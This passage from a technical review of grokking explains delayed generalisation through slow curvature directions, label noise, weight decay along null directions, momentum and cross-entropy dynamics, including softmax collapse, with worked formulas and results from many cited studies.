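All the labels so far have been correct. Levi and colleagues remark that noise in the training labels would leave the student's dynamics unchanged and only add a constant to the test loss. That is true of noise in the test labels, but noise in the training labels enters the gradient, and the student learns it. Advani and Saxe calculated the cost. Keep the factor of one half in the loss, so that the curvature h is an eigenvalue of R. If the noise has variance σ² and the starting error along an eigenvector is c, the test error along it after k steps is

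c² exp(−2ηhk) + (σ²/(nh)) (1 − exp(−ηhk))².

The first term is the signal still to be learned, and the second is the noise fitted so far. In each direction they change on the same time scale, 1/(ηh), so slow directions acquire both signal and noise late. The noise also does the most damage in these directions, because of the h in the denominator. The model fits the noise by putting large weights on features that vary by their usual amount in new examples.

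Summed over the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, the fitted noise ends at σ²γ/(1 − γ), which is 0.11σ² at γ = 0.1, σ² at γ = 0.5 and 9σ² at γ = 0.9. The factor γ/(1 − γ) also sets the length of the nuisance weights in Gning and Dohmatob's model, because correct labels act as noise for features that carry no information about them.

If one adds noise of variance 0.01 to the training labels in Levi's example at γ = 0.9, every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.009 ends training with more error than it had at the start. These directions, about 2% of the total, are among those that caused the long grokking time when the labels were clean. Test accuracy at the old tolerance would never reach 95%. Late progress along a slow direction helps if c² is larger than σ²/(nh) and harms if it is smaller.

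Even a direction that helps overall reaches its lowest error before training ends, after (1/(ηh)) ln(1 + nhc²/σ²) steps, and its error then rises slightly. No single stopping time is best for every direction, but Advani and Saxe found that stopping at the best overall time came within 3% of the best possible weight decay if the weights started at zero. In their model, training for too long does the most harm at γ = 1. They saw a similar peak in non-linear networks with a fixed random first layer. With 300 noisy training examples, the harm was greatest at about 300 hidden units.

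Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, describe a model in which slow directions first fail to pick up the signal and later hide it. In their main example, half of the input directions have covariance eigenvalue 1 and the other half 0.01. A student learns a weight matrix from the noisy outputs of a teacher whose own matrix contains a single pattern. For a signal of intermediate strength, the fast directions make that pattern stand out from the random part of the student's weights. The slow directions continue to fit noise, with weights amplified by their small variance, until the pattern can no longer be detected. When all directions learned at the same speed, a pattern that appeared remained detectable. The pattern also appeared and then disappeared in a two-layer tanh network. Coeurdoux and colleagues measure only whether the teacher's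 pattern is detectable in the weights, and leave the link to test error for later work.

Neural networks can also lose test accuracy long after they have grokked. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) reports this decline, which it calls anti-grokking, in a network trained on MNIST digits. Training accuracy stayed near-perfect while test accuracy fell, and the drop was more severe without weight decay. Fitting noise along slow directions is one possible cause, but the experiment did not measure how fast the network learned along different directions.

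### Test error that falls twice

Learning along slow directions can also lower the test error after fitting noise has raised it. The error then falls, rises and falls again during training, a pattern known as epoch-wise double descent (an epoch is one pass through the training data). *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (Heckel and Yilmaz, 2020) reproduces this pattern in linear regression with many more samples than features. Each feature contributes a U-shaped curve to the test error. The curve falls as the model learns the feature's true weight and rises as the model fits noise. If the features have different variances, their curves reach their minima at different times, and the sum of the curves can have two dips.

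In the paper's example, one feature has standard deviation 1 and true weight 1.5, and a second has standard deviation 0.15 and true weight 10. The two contribute equally to the test error at the start. With a learning rate of η = 0.05, their time constants are 20 and about 890 steps, so the model starts fitting noise through the first feature long before the second begins to improve the predictions.

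The weak feature does much less harm here than a slow direction does in Advani and Saxe's calculation. It also varies little in the test data, so a wrong weight on it adds little to the test error, and the fitted noise adds σ²/n whatever the feature's variance. When a direction varies little in the training sample only by chance, the fitted noise adds σ²/(nh) instead, which can be hundreds of times larger.

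Heckel and Yilmaz also changed the learning speeds of layers in real networks. They trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing 20% of the training labels at random. The last layer learned faster than the others, and the test error fell, rose and fell again. Lowering the last layer's learning rate removed this double descent and improved the best test error reached during training. In ResNet-18, a deeper network, slowing the later half of the layers also removed the double descent. There is no exact theory for these networks, but the experiments show that the relative learning speeds of different parts of a network can determine the shape of its test error curve.

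How much noise a feature carries matters as much as how fast it is learned. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (Stephenson and Lee, 2021) assumes that noise affects mainly the fast features and leaves the slow ones almost clean, the reverse of the case where slow directions do the most damage. In its linear model, deleting certain features from the input removes the second fall in test error, which appears only above a critical amount of noise. The experiments in *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) likewise showed no double descent without label noise.

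Although grokking in the arithmetic experiments needed no label noise, Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) argue in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* that grokking and double descent are the same process. They describe a network as a set of patterns that differ in how fast they are learned, how many training examples they can explain, and how often they succeed on new examples. The network first learns a quick and useful heuristic, then a pattern that overfits, and finally a slow pattern that generalises well. In their model, double descent turns into grokking if one changes only how much of the training set the first and last patterns can explain.

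Davies and colleagues found a candidate for the quick heuristic in division modulo 97. The network learned early that 0 divided by anything is 0, which lifted test accuracy slightly above chance. Accuracy on the other test examples then dropped below chance as the network memorised its training set. This supports the idea that networks learn patterns in sequence. But the speeds in their model are free parameters, not eigenvalues, so the model cannot predict when grokking will happen. Davies and colleagues also assume that the slow pattern generalises well and that training eventually favours it. If the slow pattern generalised poorly, the same equations would produce a late fall in test accuracy.

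Networks also don't always fit noise late. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks trained on arithmetic with some wrong labels still grokked, but they memorised the wrong labels faster than the correct ones. The gap was largest when there were few wrong labels, and it appeared with three optimizers. The linear models don't explain this gap. Until a network has learned the rule, both kinds of label are effectively arbitrary, so these models suggest that it should memorise them at the same speed.

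## Directions with no curvature and the role of weight decay

When a linear model has more features than training samples, gradient descent alone never changes its weights along some directions, called null directions, as in Levi's example with γ = 1.5. Only weight decay moves the weights along these directions, and its strength determines how long this takes, whatever the eigenvalues of the data. Neural networks often have more weights than they need to fit their training sets, so they have null directions too.

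One can roughly count the null directions. A small change in the weights must satisfy one linear equation per training output to leave all those outputs unchanged. A network with P weights and M training outputs therefore has at least P − M independent null directions. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, counted them in a small network that learns addition modulo 17. The network has 6,528 weights, and its 158 training sums, with 17 outputs each, give 2,686 equations. That leaves 3,842 null directions, or 59% of the total.

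Directions with non-zero curvature need not be slow. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) study linear regression, by default with 100 training samples, 1,000 features of variance 1/1,000 and a learning rate of 1. By the Marchenko–Pastur formula, the non-zero eigenvalues lie between about 0.0047 and 0.0173, so the time constants run from 58 to 214 steps. An estimate based on the smallest non-zero eigenvalue would have training finish within about a thousand steps, but it leaves out the 900 null directions, which account for 90% of the test loss at the start. Without weight decay, that part of the loss would never decrease.

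### Which null directions matter

Not every null direction affects test accuracy. Kim separates those that do from those that don't by comparing two matrices. One is the data covariance R of the training set, and the other, R_pop, is the same average taken over all possible inputs. If the weights move by a vector v, the training predictions change by vᵀRv on average (after squaring), and predictions on new inputs change by vᵀR_pop v. Weight space then splits into three parts, which are easiest to picture in an image classifier with one weight per pixel:

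| Directions | Training predictions | Predictions on new inputs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting | change | usually change | a pixel that varies between training images |
| Grokking | stay the same | change | a pixel that is black in every training image but not in every image |
| Inert | stay the same | stay the same | a pixel that is black in every image |

"Grokking subspace" is Kim's term; "fitting" and "inert" are plain names for the other two. Networks have inert directions even when every input varies. A ReLU unit passes on positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so doubling the weights going into it and halving those coming out doesn't change the network's output.

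For the modulo-17 network, Kim computed how the null directions affect 120 sums outside the training set. They could change all 120 × 17 = 2,040 outputs for these sums independently, so at least 2,040 of the 3,842 null directions are grokking directions. The whole addition table has only 289 × 17 = 4,913 outputs, so at least 1,615 of the null directions are inert. For a network, these counts hold only to first order and at one point in training, because the null directions can turn as the weights change.

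### From weight decay to a number of steps

Weight decay of strength λ adds (λ/2)|w|² to the training loss, and so λw to the gradient. Along an eigenvector with curvature h, each step of plain gradient descent then multiplies the remaining error by 1 − η(h + λ). The component of the weights along that eigenvector converges to h/(h + λ) of the value it would reach without weight decay, so weight decay changes it little if λ is much smaller than h.

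Along a null direction h is zero and the training data exert no force. If c is the component of the weights in that direction, then

c(k+1) = (1 − ηλ) c(k), and hence c(k) = (1 − ηλ)ᵏ c(0).

To find when c has shrunk from its initial size c₀ to some tolerance c₁, set the right-hand side equal to c₁ and take logarithms:

k = ln(c₀/c₁) / (−ln(1 − ηλ)) ≈ (1/(ηλ)) ln(c₀/c₁).

Xu and colleagues' default weight decay is 0.0001, which gives a time constant of 10,000 steps in the directions with no curvature. Starting from random weights of variance 1, the training loss should fall below 0.01 after about 215 steps and the test loss after about 23,000. Halving the weight decay would nearly double the time for the test loss and barely change the time for the training loss.

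Momentum speeds this up. In the heavy-ball method that Kim analyses, each step is the new gradient step plus a fraction β of the previous step:

v(k+1) = βv(k) − η × gradient, w(k+1) = w(k) + v(k+1).

In a null direction the gradient is just λc. Since v(k) is the difference between the last two positions, the two equations combine into

c(k+1) = (1 + β − ηλ) c(k) − β c(k−1).

Trying a solution of the form c(k) = ρᵏ gives the quadratic ρ² − (1 + β − ηλ)ρ + β = 0. Without weight decay its roots are 1, for a weight that stays where it is, and β, for leftover velocity dying away. A little weight decay lowers the larger root to about 1 − ηλ/(1 − β), so

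k ≈ ((1 − β)/(ηλ)) ln(c₀/c₁).

The factor 1/(1 − β) is the sum 1 + β + β² + …, because each small pull towards zero is repeated in every later step, multiplied by β each time. The approximation is good when ηλ is much smaller than (1 − β)². If ηλ exceeds (1 − √β)², the weight oscillates around zero as it shrinks.

All this assumes that weight decay enters through the gradient and therefore builds up in the momentum. Many optimizers instead use decoupled weight decay, which shrinks the weights directly at each step. The decay then doesn't build up in the momentum, and once any initial velocity has died away, c is multiplied by 1 − ηλ at each step, as in plain gradient descent. With β = 0.9, this takes ten times as long as weight decay through the gradient at the same η and λ, so time constants can differ tenfold between papers that report the same hyperparameters.

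Kim does not analyse adaptive optimizers such as AdamW, the version of Adam with decoupled weight decay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong et al., 2026) reports 293 training runs on modular arithmetic and a related task, mostly with AdamW. The delay was roughly inversely proportional to λ and to η. When ηλ was 0.001, the weights shrank at a fitted rate of 0.00141 per step, about 40% faster than the simple formula predicts. Predictions of the delay from quantities measured at the time of fitting had an average error of 35%.

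### Kim's tests

Kim first checked the formulas in a linear model with 60 weights, 20 input dimensions and 8 training examples. This model has 8 fitting, 12 grokking and 40 inert directions. With η = 0.05, λ = 0.002 and β = 0.95, the exact root predicts that the grokking component shrinks by 0.0020847 per step, and the measured rate agreed to six digits. Across 36 combinations of η, λ and β, the measured rates were within 0.01% of the predictions and the step counts within 2.2%. Decoupled weight decay slowed the shrinking by a factor of about 21, close to the predicted 20.

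In another check, Kim paused training after the model had fitted its data and multiplied the grokking component by factors from 0.03 to 30. This changed none of the predictions on the training data, but it shifted the remaining time by 480 steps for each factor of e (about 2.7), exactly matching the logarithmic relationship. As Kim says, these runs verify the algebra and the code. Their outcome was almost guaranteed, and they do not show that the mechanism operates in a neural network.

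The modular-addition network is a real test. It has two layers, 128 hidden units that square their inputs, and a squared loss. Kim trained it on 55% of the table, starting from weights five times the usual size so that it would memorise first. With β = 0.9, η = 0.2 and λ = 0.0003, the predicted time constant is

(1 − 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.0003) ≈ 1,670 steps.

The network reached 100% training accuracy at about step 400, 50% test accuracy at about step 7,000 and 90% test accuracy at about step 10,500, roughly 26 times as many steps as it took to fit the training set. About six time constants passed between fitting the training set and reaching 90% test accuracy, enough for weight decay to shrink a null component by a factor of about 400. The theory does not specify how much shrinkage the network needs before it generalises, so it predicts how the delay scales but not how long it is.

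Kim then trained the network with 27 combinations of η, λ and β. Among the runs that reached 90% test accuracy in the time allowed, the number of steps needed to reach it grew in proportion to (1 − β)/(ηλ). The slope on logarithmic axes was 1.01, and the theory predicts 1.

This result is weaker evidence for the role of weight decay than it may seem. Nearly any explanation would predict the dependence on (1 − β)/η, since momentum, like the learning rate, mostly changes the speed along the same path. Only the dependence on λ is specific to weight decay, and λ varied only threefold. If λ had no effect, a fit to the full grid would still have a slope of about 0.79. The measured slope of 1.01 does suggest that weight decay matters, but every run used the same data split and initial weights.

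The end of training allows a more direct comparison. In the linear model, once the fitting directions have settled, the test loss differs from its final value by

Aρᵏ + Bρ²ᵏ,

where ρ is the larger root from the momentum calculation. B is positive, but A can have either sign. If A is negative, the test loss can drop below its final value and then rise again, so weight decay can also make predictions worse. A is zero if the final weights minimise the test loss along the grokking directions, and the excess loss then falls twice as fast.

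For the modular-addition network, ρ corresponds to a decay rate of 0.00060 per step. Kim measured a rate of 0.00045 for the test loss, which is 25% slower. The agreement depends on comparing the measurement with the Aρᵏ term. If A were zero, the predicted rate would be 0.0012, or 2.7 times the measured rate. Kim does not independently establish whether A is zero for this network.

The least favourable result for the theory is that the component of the weights along the grokking directions shrank several times more slowly than predicted. Kim measured this component by computing the directions at step 2,000 and holding them fixed. Kim attributes the slow shrinkage to the directions rotating as the network's features changed, which soon made the ones computed at step 2,000 out of date. That is plausible, but this was the only direct measurement of null directions shrinking in a network, and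 it did not match the theory.

### Proved delays in ridge regression

Linear regression with weight decay is known as ridge regression, and Xu and colleagues prove that it can grok. Their theorem covers the early fit, the long period of poor test performance and the eventual success. The teacher and student are as in Levi's model, with w* for the teacher's weights and w₀ for the student's random starting weights, which have variance σ₀². Let t₁ be the last step at which the training loss is still at least E, and t₂ the first step at which the test loss is at most E. For P features and n samples, with high probability,

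t₁ ≤ ln(6b²|w₀|²/E) / (2ηh_min)

t₂ ≥ ln((P − n)σ₀² / (2a²)) / (4ηλ), with a = √(E/h_pop) + |w*|.

Here b is the greatest possible length of a feature vector, h_min is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of R, and h_pop is the smallest eigenvalue of R_pop. The typical squared length of the initial weights in the null directions is (P − n)σ₀², and the test loss must be above E as long as that length exceeds the threshold a. The data spectrum therefore limits how long the training loss stays high, while weight decay controls how long the test loss stays high, so a small enough λ makes the delay as long as one likes.

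The theorem requires small λ, enough samples, and, if the initial weights are small, many more features than samples. It also requires every direction to affect new predictions. If even one direction were inert, h_pop would be zero, a would be infinite, and the bound on t₂ would be useless. Kim avoids this problem by removing the inert directions before analysing how fast the test loss falls.

The bounds are loose but of the right order of magnitude. For the default experiment, a sharper version for Gaussian features gives t₁ below about 1,500 steps and t₂ above about 12,000, while the earlier estimates were 215 and 23,000. In their simulations, Xu and colleagues found that t₂ was proportional to 1/λ and that both times grew logarithmically with the size of the initial weights.

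In that experiment, the teacher's weight vector has length 1 and the features have variance 1/1,000, so a model that always outputs zero has a test loss of 0.001, well below the threshold of 0.01. The student can therefore reach the threshold without learning the teacher's weights, once weight decay has removed its own random initial weights. This is the same forgetting as in the two-feature model, with λ in place of the small variance. With enough samples, the theorem also covers teachers that a zero model would fail to match.

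The same reservation applies to the neural network experiments. Xu and colleagues trained both layers of a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units on 50 examples, and the delay depended on the weight decay, the sample size and the initial scale much as in ridge regression. But the target was the zero function, so again training only had to remove the network's initial output. Smaller weight decay also lengthened the delay in a network that learned a non-zero target, the output of a single ReLU unit, but that network had a fixed random first layer and was therefore a linear model.

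Below the interpolation threshold, the case covered in the previous section, removing samples lowers the smallest eigenvalue and delays generalisation. With many more features than samples, removing samples raises the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, so the model fits its training set sooner, while t₂ hardly changes. Xu and colleagues saw the gap widen for this reason. In the arithmetic experiments of Power and colleagues, by contrast, less data made the network generalise much later but hardly changed when it fitted its training set. The weight-decay law does not explain that result, because the rate ηλ does not depend on the number of samples. Kim lists it among the theory's open questions.

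### Drift along a curved set of solutions

In a linear model, the weights that fit the training data perfectly form a flat set, and the null directions are the same everywhere on it. In a neural network, this set is generally curved. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) prove in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* that small weight decay still produces two phases. They use gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size η goes to zero, with time measured as η times the number of steps.

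Early in training, the weights follow almost the same path as they would without weight decay and reach a set of solutions. They then drift along this set over times of order 1/λ. At each point on the set, weight decay pulls the weights partly in a direction that would raise the training loss and partly along the set. The gradient of the loss cancels the first part of this pull, and the second part moves the weights towards solutions with a smaller |w|². For linear regression, this drift reduces to the exponential decay derived above.

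The proof assumes that the non-zero curvatures on the solution set stay above some fixed positive value. This assumption excludes very slow fitting directions and so allows a clean separation between the phases. The proof also assumes that the weights stay bounded without weight decay. This rules out classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, once they can separate their training classes perfectly.

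Boursier and colleagues call the theorem a "purely optimisation result". It describes when the weights will shrink, but not whether smaller weights make better predictions. In a linear model, shrinking the weights often improves predictions only up to a point. For Levi's student with γ = 1.5, if student and teacher start with independent random weights of the same typical size, the null directions leave a test loss of one third before weight decay acts. Half of this comes from the student's initial weights and half from the teacher's weights, about which the training data carry no information in these directions. Removing the student's part lowers the loss to about one sixth, and further training cannot remove the rest.

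When a model multiplies weights together, shrinking them can do more than erase their initial values. In one experiment, Boursier and colleagues hid half the entries of a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3, which is a sum of three simple patterns, each the product of a column and a row. The model was a product of two 20 × 10 matrices, so it could use up to ten patterns. With λ = 0.001, it fitted the visible entries by about time 1, but it used many patterns and got the hidden entries wrong. All but three patterns began to fade from about time 100, and the model had recovered the hidden entries by about time 10,000.

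A model that predicted zero would have failed this test. Weight decay succeeds here because shrinking the two factors of a matrix product favours solutions with few patterns, and the true matrix has few. Weight decay similarly favoured functions with fewer kinks in a ReLU network fitted to ten points on a curve, though the theorem does not cover ReLU units.

### What is left of the eigenvalue account

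The explanation based on slow directions still holds if we add weight decay to the training loss before measuring its curvature, which turns h into h + λ. The null directions then become the slowest, with curvature λ, and take 1/(ηλ) steps instead of infinitely many. The data still determine which directions are null and how soon the model fits its training set, but weight decay sets the rate of the late improvement. The measured smallest non-zero eigenvalue may then be unrelated to the grokking time.

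When a slow direction has a small curvature h, weight decay λ adds to it. In the two-feature model with ε = 0.001, weight decay of 0.009 would raise the total to 0.01 and cut the plateau from about 23,000 steps to about 2,300. This does no harm because the correct weight on the weak feature is zero. In Levi's model at γ = 0.9, the slowest direction carries signal and has a curvature of about 0.005. The same weight decay would speed up learning in that direction, but the weight would stop at 37% of its correct value.

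One can tell the two cases apart by changing λ while keeping the data fixed. If null directions cause the delay, halving λ should double it. If slow fitting directions cause it, and their curvature is well above λ, halving λ should hardly change the delay.

However, a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) does not show that the null directions of a fixed linear model are responsible. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (*A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, 2026) obtain the same scaling from a theory in which weight decay drives changes in the network's features. They observed this scaling in a grid of 84 × 90 settings for a simple network, and in a transformer. They point out that timing alone cannot distinguish their mechanism from Kim's. The failed measurement with fixed directions therefore matters more than the slope of 1.01.

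Shrinking the weights may not be necessary either. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that networks learning modular arithmetic normally generalise when the total size of their weights has fallen to a particular value. Holding the size above that value delayed generalisation but did not prevent it. However, the null components could still have shrunk while others grew.

The law does not explain grokking without weight decay, because the delay it predicts is infinite at λ = 0. Boursier and colleagues write that, as far as they know, regression cannot grok without weight decay, but Levi's model does so through slow fitting directions, and Gning and Dohmatob's model also groks without it. Kim also cites a two-layer network that groks modular arithmetic without any explicit regularisation. In that network, the late improvement has to come from the small training loss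 that remains after it has fitted its data.

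## Cross-entropy training, where curvature shrinks over time

The solved models so far mostly used squared loss, but most classifiers train with cross-entropy, which behaves differently once the model gets the training examples right. Squared loss gives every output a fixed target, and in a linear model its curvature never changes. Cross-entropy has no such target, because more confidence in a correct answer always lowers the loss slightly. The weights therefore keep growing, and the gradient and curvature shrink as they do. At any given step a direction still has the time constant 1/(ηh), but h keeps falling.

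With two classes, cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss. Let y be the label, +1 or −1, and let m = y wᵀx be the example's margin, which is positive when the answer is right and large when the model is confident. Then

loss = ln(1 + e^(−m)), and for large m, gradient ≈ e^(−m) |x| and curvature ≈ e^(−m) |x|².

An example with a margin of 10 pushes on the weights about 22,000 times less than a badly misclassified one.

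The simplest case has one weight w, one example with x = 1 and the loss e^(−w), which approximates the logistic loss at large margins. Each step adds ηe^(−w) to the weight. If w starts at zero and the steps are small, then after k steps w ≈ ln(1 + ηk) and the curvature is about 1/(1 + ηk). The time constant is therefore about k + 1/η, which is also the number of further steps needed to halve the loss. Once k is much larger than 1/η, this is about as many steps as training has already taken.

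### Powers of time instead of exponentials

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens to a linear classifier when some linear boundary through the origin separates the training classes. The weights follow

w(k) = ŵ ln k + ρ(k).

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Its decision boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples, the support vectors. These dominate the gradient late in training because examples with larger margins contribute exponentially less to it. The remainder ρ contains everything else, including the effect of the initial weights, and stays bounded for almost all datasets.

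Predictions depend only on the direction of w. The error in direction shrinks as 1/ln k, while the loss falls as 1/k. Halving this error requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why further training can improve a classifier whose training loss is already tiny.

Without weight decay, the initial weights along null directions never change, as under squared loss, but here the growing part of w eventually becomes much larger than they are. This can take a very long time. If ŵ has length 1 and the null component has length 3, the growing part is ten times as long as the null component only when ln k = 30, after about 10¹³ steps. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that gradient descent would need about 10¹⁰⁰ steps to grok with cross-entropy and no weight decay.

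Much of this slowness comes from the shrinking gradients. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar, 2018) proves that, for linear models with exponential loss, increasing the step size to compensate improves the convergence rate from 1/ln k to ln k/√k, where k is the number of steps.

The remainder ρ also settles slowly, and here eigenvalues return. Multiply each support vector xᵢ by its label, and write ŵ = Σ αᵢxᵢ with positive coefficients αᵢ. Late in training, η times the curvature matrix of the loss is approximately H/k, where H = Σ αᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ. If r is the distance of ρ from its final value along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue κ, then

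r(k+1) ≈ (1 − κ/k) r(k), and hence r(k) ∝ k^(−κ).

Under cross-entropy, the factor gradually approaches 1 instead of staying at 1 − ηh as it did under squared loss. The product is then a power of k whose exponent does not depend on the learning rate. With κ = 0.5, cutting the remaining error tenfold takes 100 times as many steps as training has already used. With κ = 0.1, it takes 10¹⁰ times as many.

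Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, prove that the remainder converges at least as fast as k^(−p), up to a constant, with

p = min(κ_min, 1, θ − 1).

κ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of H on the span of the support vectors, and θ is the smallest margin that ŵ gives to any other training example. If θ is close to 1, those other examples lie almost as near to the boundary as the support vectors, and their influence takes long to die away. The 1 in the formula never decides the matter, because ŵ is itself an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue 1, so κ_min cannot be larger.

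### A boundary that drifts and returns

It would be natural to expect κ_min to set the grokking time as well, but in the model of Vedantam and colleagues it does not. Their classifier has a bias b, a constant added to the output, and the best boundary passes through the origin, so the correct bias is zero. Training goes through three phases:

1. All training examples influence the bias. If the two classes are the same size, it stays near zero while the weights turn towards a good direction.
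2. The support vectors take over. If one class has more of them, they push the bias away from zero and the boundary moves off the origin. Vedantam and colleagues call this "unlearning".
3. The bias settles, but |w| keeps growing. The boundary's distance from the origin is |b|/|w|, so it returns at a rate of 1/ln k.

The delay comes from the third phase, whose length grows exponentially with the final bias. That bias depends on the imbalance between the support vectors of the two classes. The eigenvalue only helps to bound the end time of the first phase.

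In two-dimensional experiments with 1,000 points per class, Vedantam and colleagues placed different numbers of support vectors on the two sides of the boundary. The theory predicted final biases of 0.144, 0.092, 0.049 and 0, and the measured values were about 0.14, 0.085, 0.045 and 0. With unequal numbers, accuracy fell to 50% and recovered only after about a million steps on test points that all lay within 0.01 of the boundary, in a square 10 units wide. When they compared the two kinds of test set, accuracy on ordinary test points reached nearly 100% within about 100 steps. Most of the effect therefore comes from the choice of test points, as in the two-feature model.

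The timing theorem is also hard to test on these runs. For a bias of 0.144, its lower bound on the generalisation time is little more than one step. The gap between the classes is so narrow that ŵ has length 2,000. After ten million steps ŵ ln k would have length 32,000, but the trained weights were still of order one. Although the biases match, training was still far from the regime where the weights follow ŵ ln k.

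Vedantam and colleagues then trained a deep network to tell handwritten 4s from 9s in MNIST. The 4s had slightly fewer training images but more support vectors (195 against 178 in one run), and the output bias shifted towards them, to about 0.16. When 9 was relabelled as the positive class, the bias was about −0.11. Estimating the bias from support vector counts, which worked for the planted data, would give 0.05 and −0.04. These have the correct signs but are too small in magnitude. The boundary's distance from the origin rose until about step 10,000 and then fell, as predicted. Test accuracy stayed near 100% throughout, so generalisation was not delayed, and the researchers write that they do not observe grokking "in its usual form".

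### Data that can barely be separated

Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, found a logistic model that does grok when the training and test data come from the same distribution. One feature determines the label exactly, and the other d features are pure noise, with standard deviation σ relative to the size of the useful feature. If b is the weight on the useful feature and w is the vector of weights on the noise features, test accuracy is Φ(b/(σ|w|)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

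Long-run behaviour depends on whether the noise features alone could fit all the training labels. For large samples, this becomes possible when γ, the number of noise features per training example, exceeds ½. This threshold is lower than the γ = 1 in Levi's regression model because a classifier only has to get the signs right. Above ½, both b and |w| grow like ln k, and test accuracy levels off below 100%. Below ½, the noise weights stop growing at a finite length while b keeps growing, so test accuracy eventually approaches 100%.

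Just below ½, that finite length is very large. If σ is large too, the noise weights approach it quickly and fit the training set, and b then has to outgrow them at a logarithmic pace. Beck and colleagues reduce this to a model with two training points, in which the noise weights settle at

σ|w| = ln(1/(1 − 2γ)) / (2(1 − γ)).

For 95% test accuracy, b must reach 1.645 times this value. If the noise is strong enough for its weights to settle almost at once, and b starts at zero, the two-point equations give these times at η = 0.01:

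| γ | Final σ\|w\| | b needed for 95% | Steps to 95% test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1,000 |
| 0.49 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 100,000 |
| 0.499 | 6.2 | 10.2 | 5,300,000 |

The required b grows only fivefold down the table, but b increases like ln k, so the number of steps grows five-thousandfold. In simulations of the full model with 40,000 examples and σ = 5, Beck and colleagues saw pronounced grokking only as γ approached ½ from below. Being close to the threshold is not enough under gradient descent, because with weak noise b keeps pace with the noise weights. (With Adam, they saw grokking even at σ = 1.)

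The slow-direction account explains part of this, since the noise features have larger variance and gradient descent learns them faster. But σ = 5 makes the variance ratio only 25, so explaining the very long delays also requires the shrinking gradient.

### Growing confidence and rounding errors

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) offers a rival explanation based on the growth of the weights. In many networks, multiplying all the weights by a constant greater than 1 multiplies every output by a larger constant. This leaves the predictions unchanged but lowers the cross-entropy once all the training answers are correct, so the gradient comes to point largely along the existing weights. In the output layer of small networks trained on modular addition, Prieto and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 (1 is perfect alignment)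 between the updates and this direction.

Rounding error eventually affects cross-entropy training. Cross-entropy uses the softmax function, which exponentiates the network's outputs (called logits) and divides each result by their sum. When the correct logit is far enough ahead of the others, by about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, the other terms are too small to change the sum, and the loss and the gradient for the correct class round to exactly zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. Networks trained without weight decay on 40% of the addition table modulo 113 never did better than chance on the test set. With more data, test accuracy rose at first but stopped rising when collapse began, which happened later in 64-bit arithmetic.

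They tried two remedies. StableMax replaces the exponential in softmax with x + 1 for positive x and 1/(1 − x) for negative x. With this change alone, networks grokked without weight decay, even though their weights grew substantially. The other remedy, the orthogonal gradient (written ⊥Grad), removes the part of the gradient g that lies along the weights:

w(k+1) = w(k) − η [g − (wᵀg / wᵀw) w].

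With this update, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without first overfitting. The update also beat the best weight decay setting on modular addition. Increasing weight decay shortened the delay up to a point, but a value of 8 kept the network from fully generalising.

The StableMax result is weaker evidence about rounding than it looks, because StableMax addresses both the rounding error and the vanishing gradient by making the gradient shrink as a power of the logits instead of exponentially. StableMax may also lead to a different solution, since Nacson and colleagues' proof that gradient descent finds the maximum-margin direction does not extend to losses that fall this slowly.

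Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, isolated the effect of rounding error by rewriting the calculation so that it gives the true cross-entropy gradient. On a²+b² modulo 97 without weight decay, the standard version reached 61% test accuracy, then dropped to 23% when it hit the precision limit around step 1,250. The repaired version reached 85%. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, the repair raised average test accuracy from 94% to 100%, and the networks still grokked after a delay, though a shorter one.

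Rounding also stops the weights from growing like ln k. Liu and colleagues showed that, after collapse, the gradient for the correct class is zero while those for the wrong classes remain nonzero. This imbalance reinforces itself and makes part of the weights grow exponentially until the loss spikes. The growth of weights in a long 32-bit run may therefore be weak evidence for or against the theory of Soudry and colleagues.

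### Another slow direction, or a different cause

Rounding is a different cause. It stops learning at a fixed margin, and no eigenvalue determines when.

The growth in confidence is closer to the slow-direction account, though the direction along the weights is not the slow one, since the gradient is largest there. Moving along the weights reduces the curvature in the other directions too, including any that would improve test accuracy. In the linear theory, this reduction is the factor 1/k in H/k, and it would slow training even if all the eigenvalues of H were equal. The orthogonal gradient prevents most of this slowing by keeping the length of the weights nearly constant. Its success therefore fits an account in which useful directions become slow during training, whatever their initial curvature.

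*What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026) supports this reading with an experiment on addition modulo 59 that held the total size of the weights fixed during training. Making that fixed size 15% larger increased the time to 90% test accuracy from 3,675 to 12,600 steps. With the weights still at the larger size, dividing the logits by 1.7 before computing the loss reduced the time to 3,450 steps. The time to fit the training set hardly changed, from 175 to 200 steps. There was no softmax collapse at the larger size, and 64-bit arithmetic gave nearly the same delay, so large logits can delay generalisation without any rounding error. However, Truong trained with AdamW, so 1/(ηh) does not predict these times directly.

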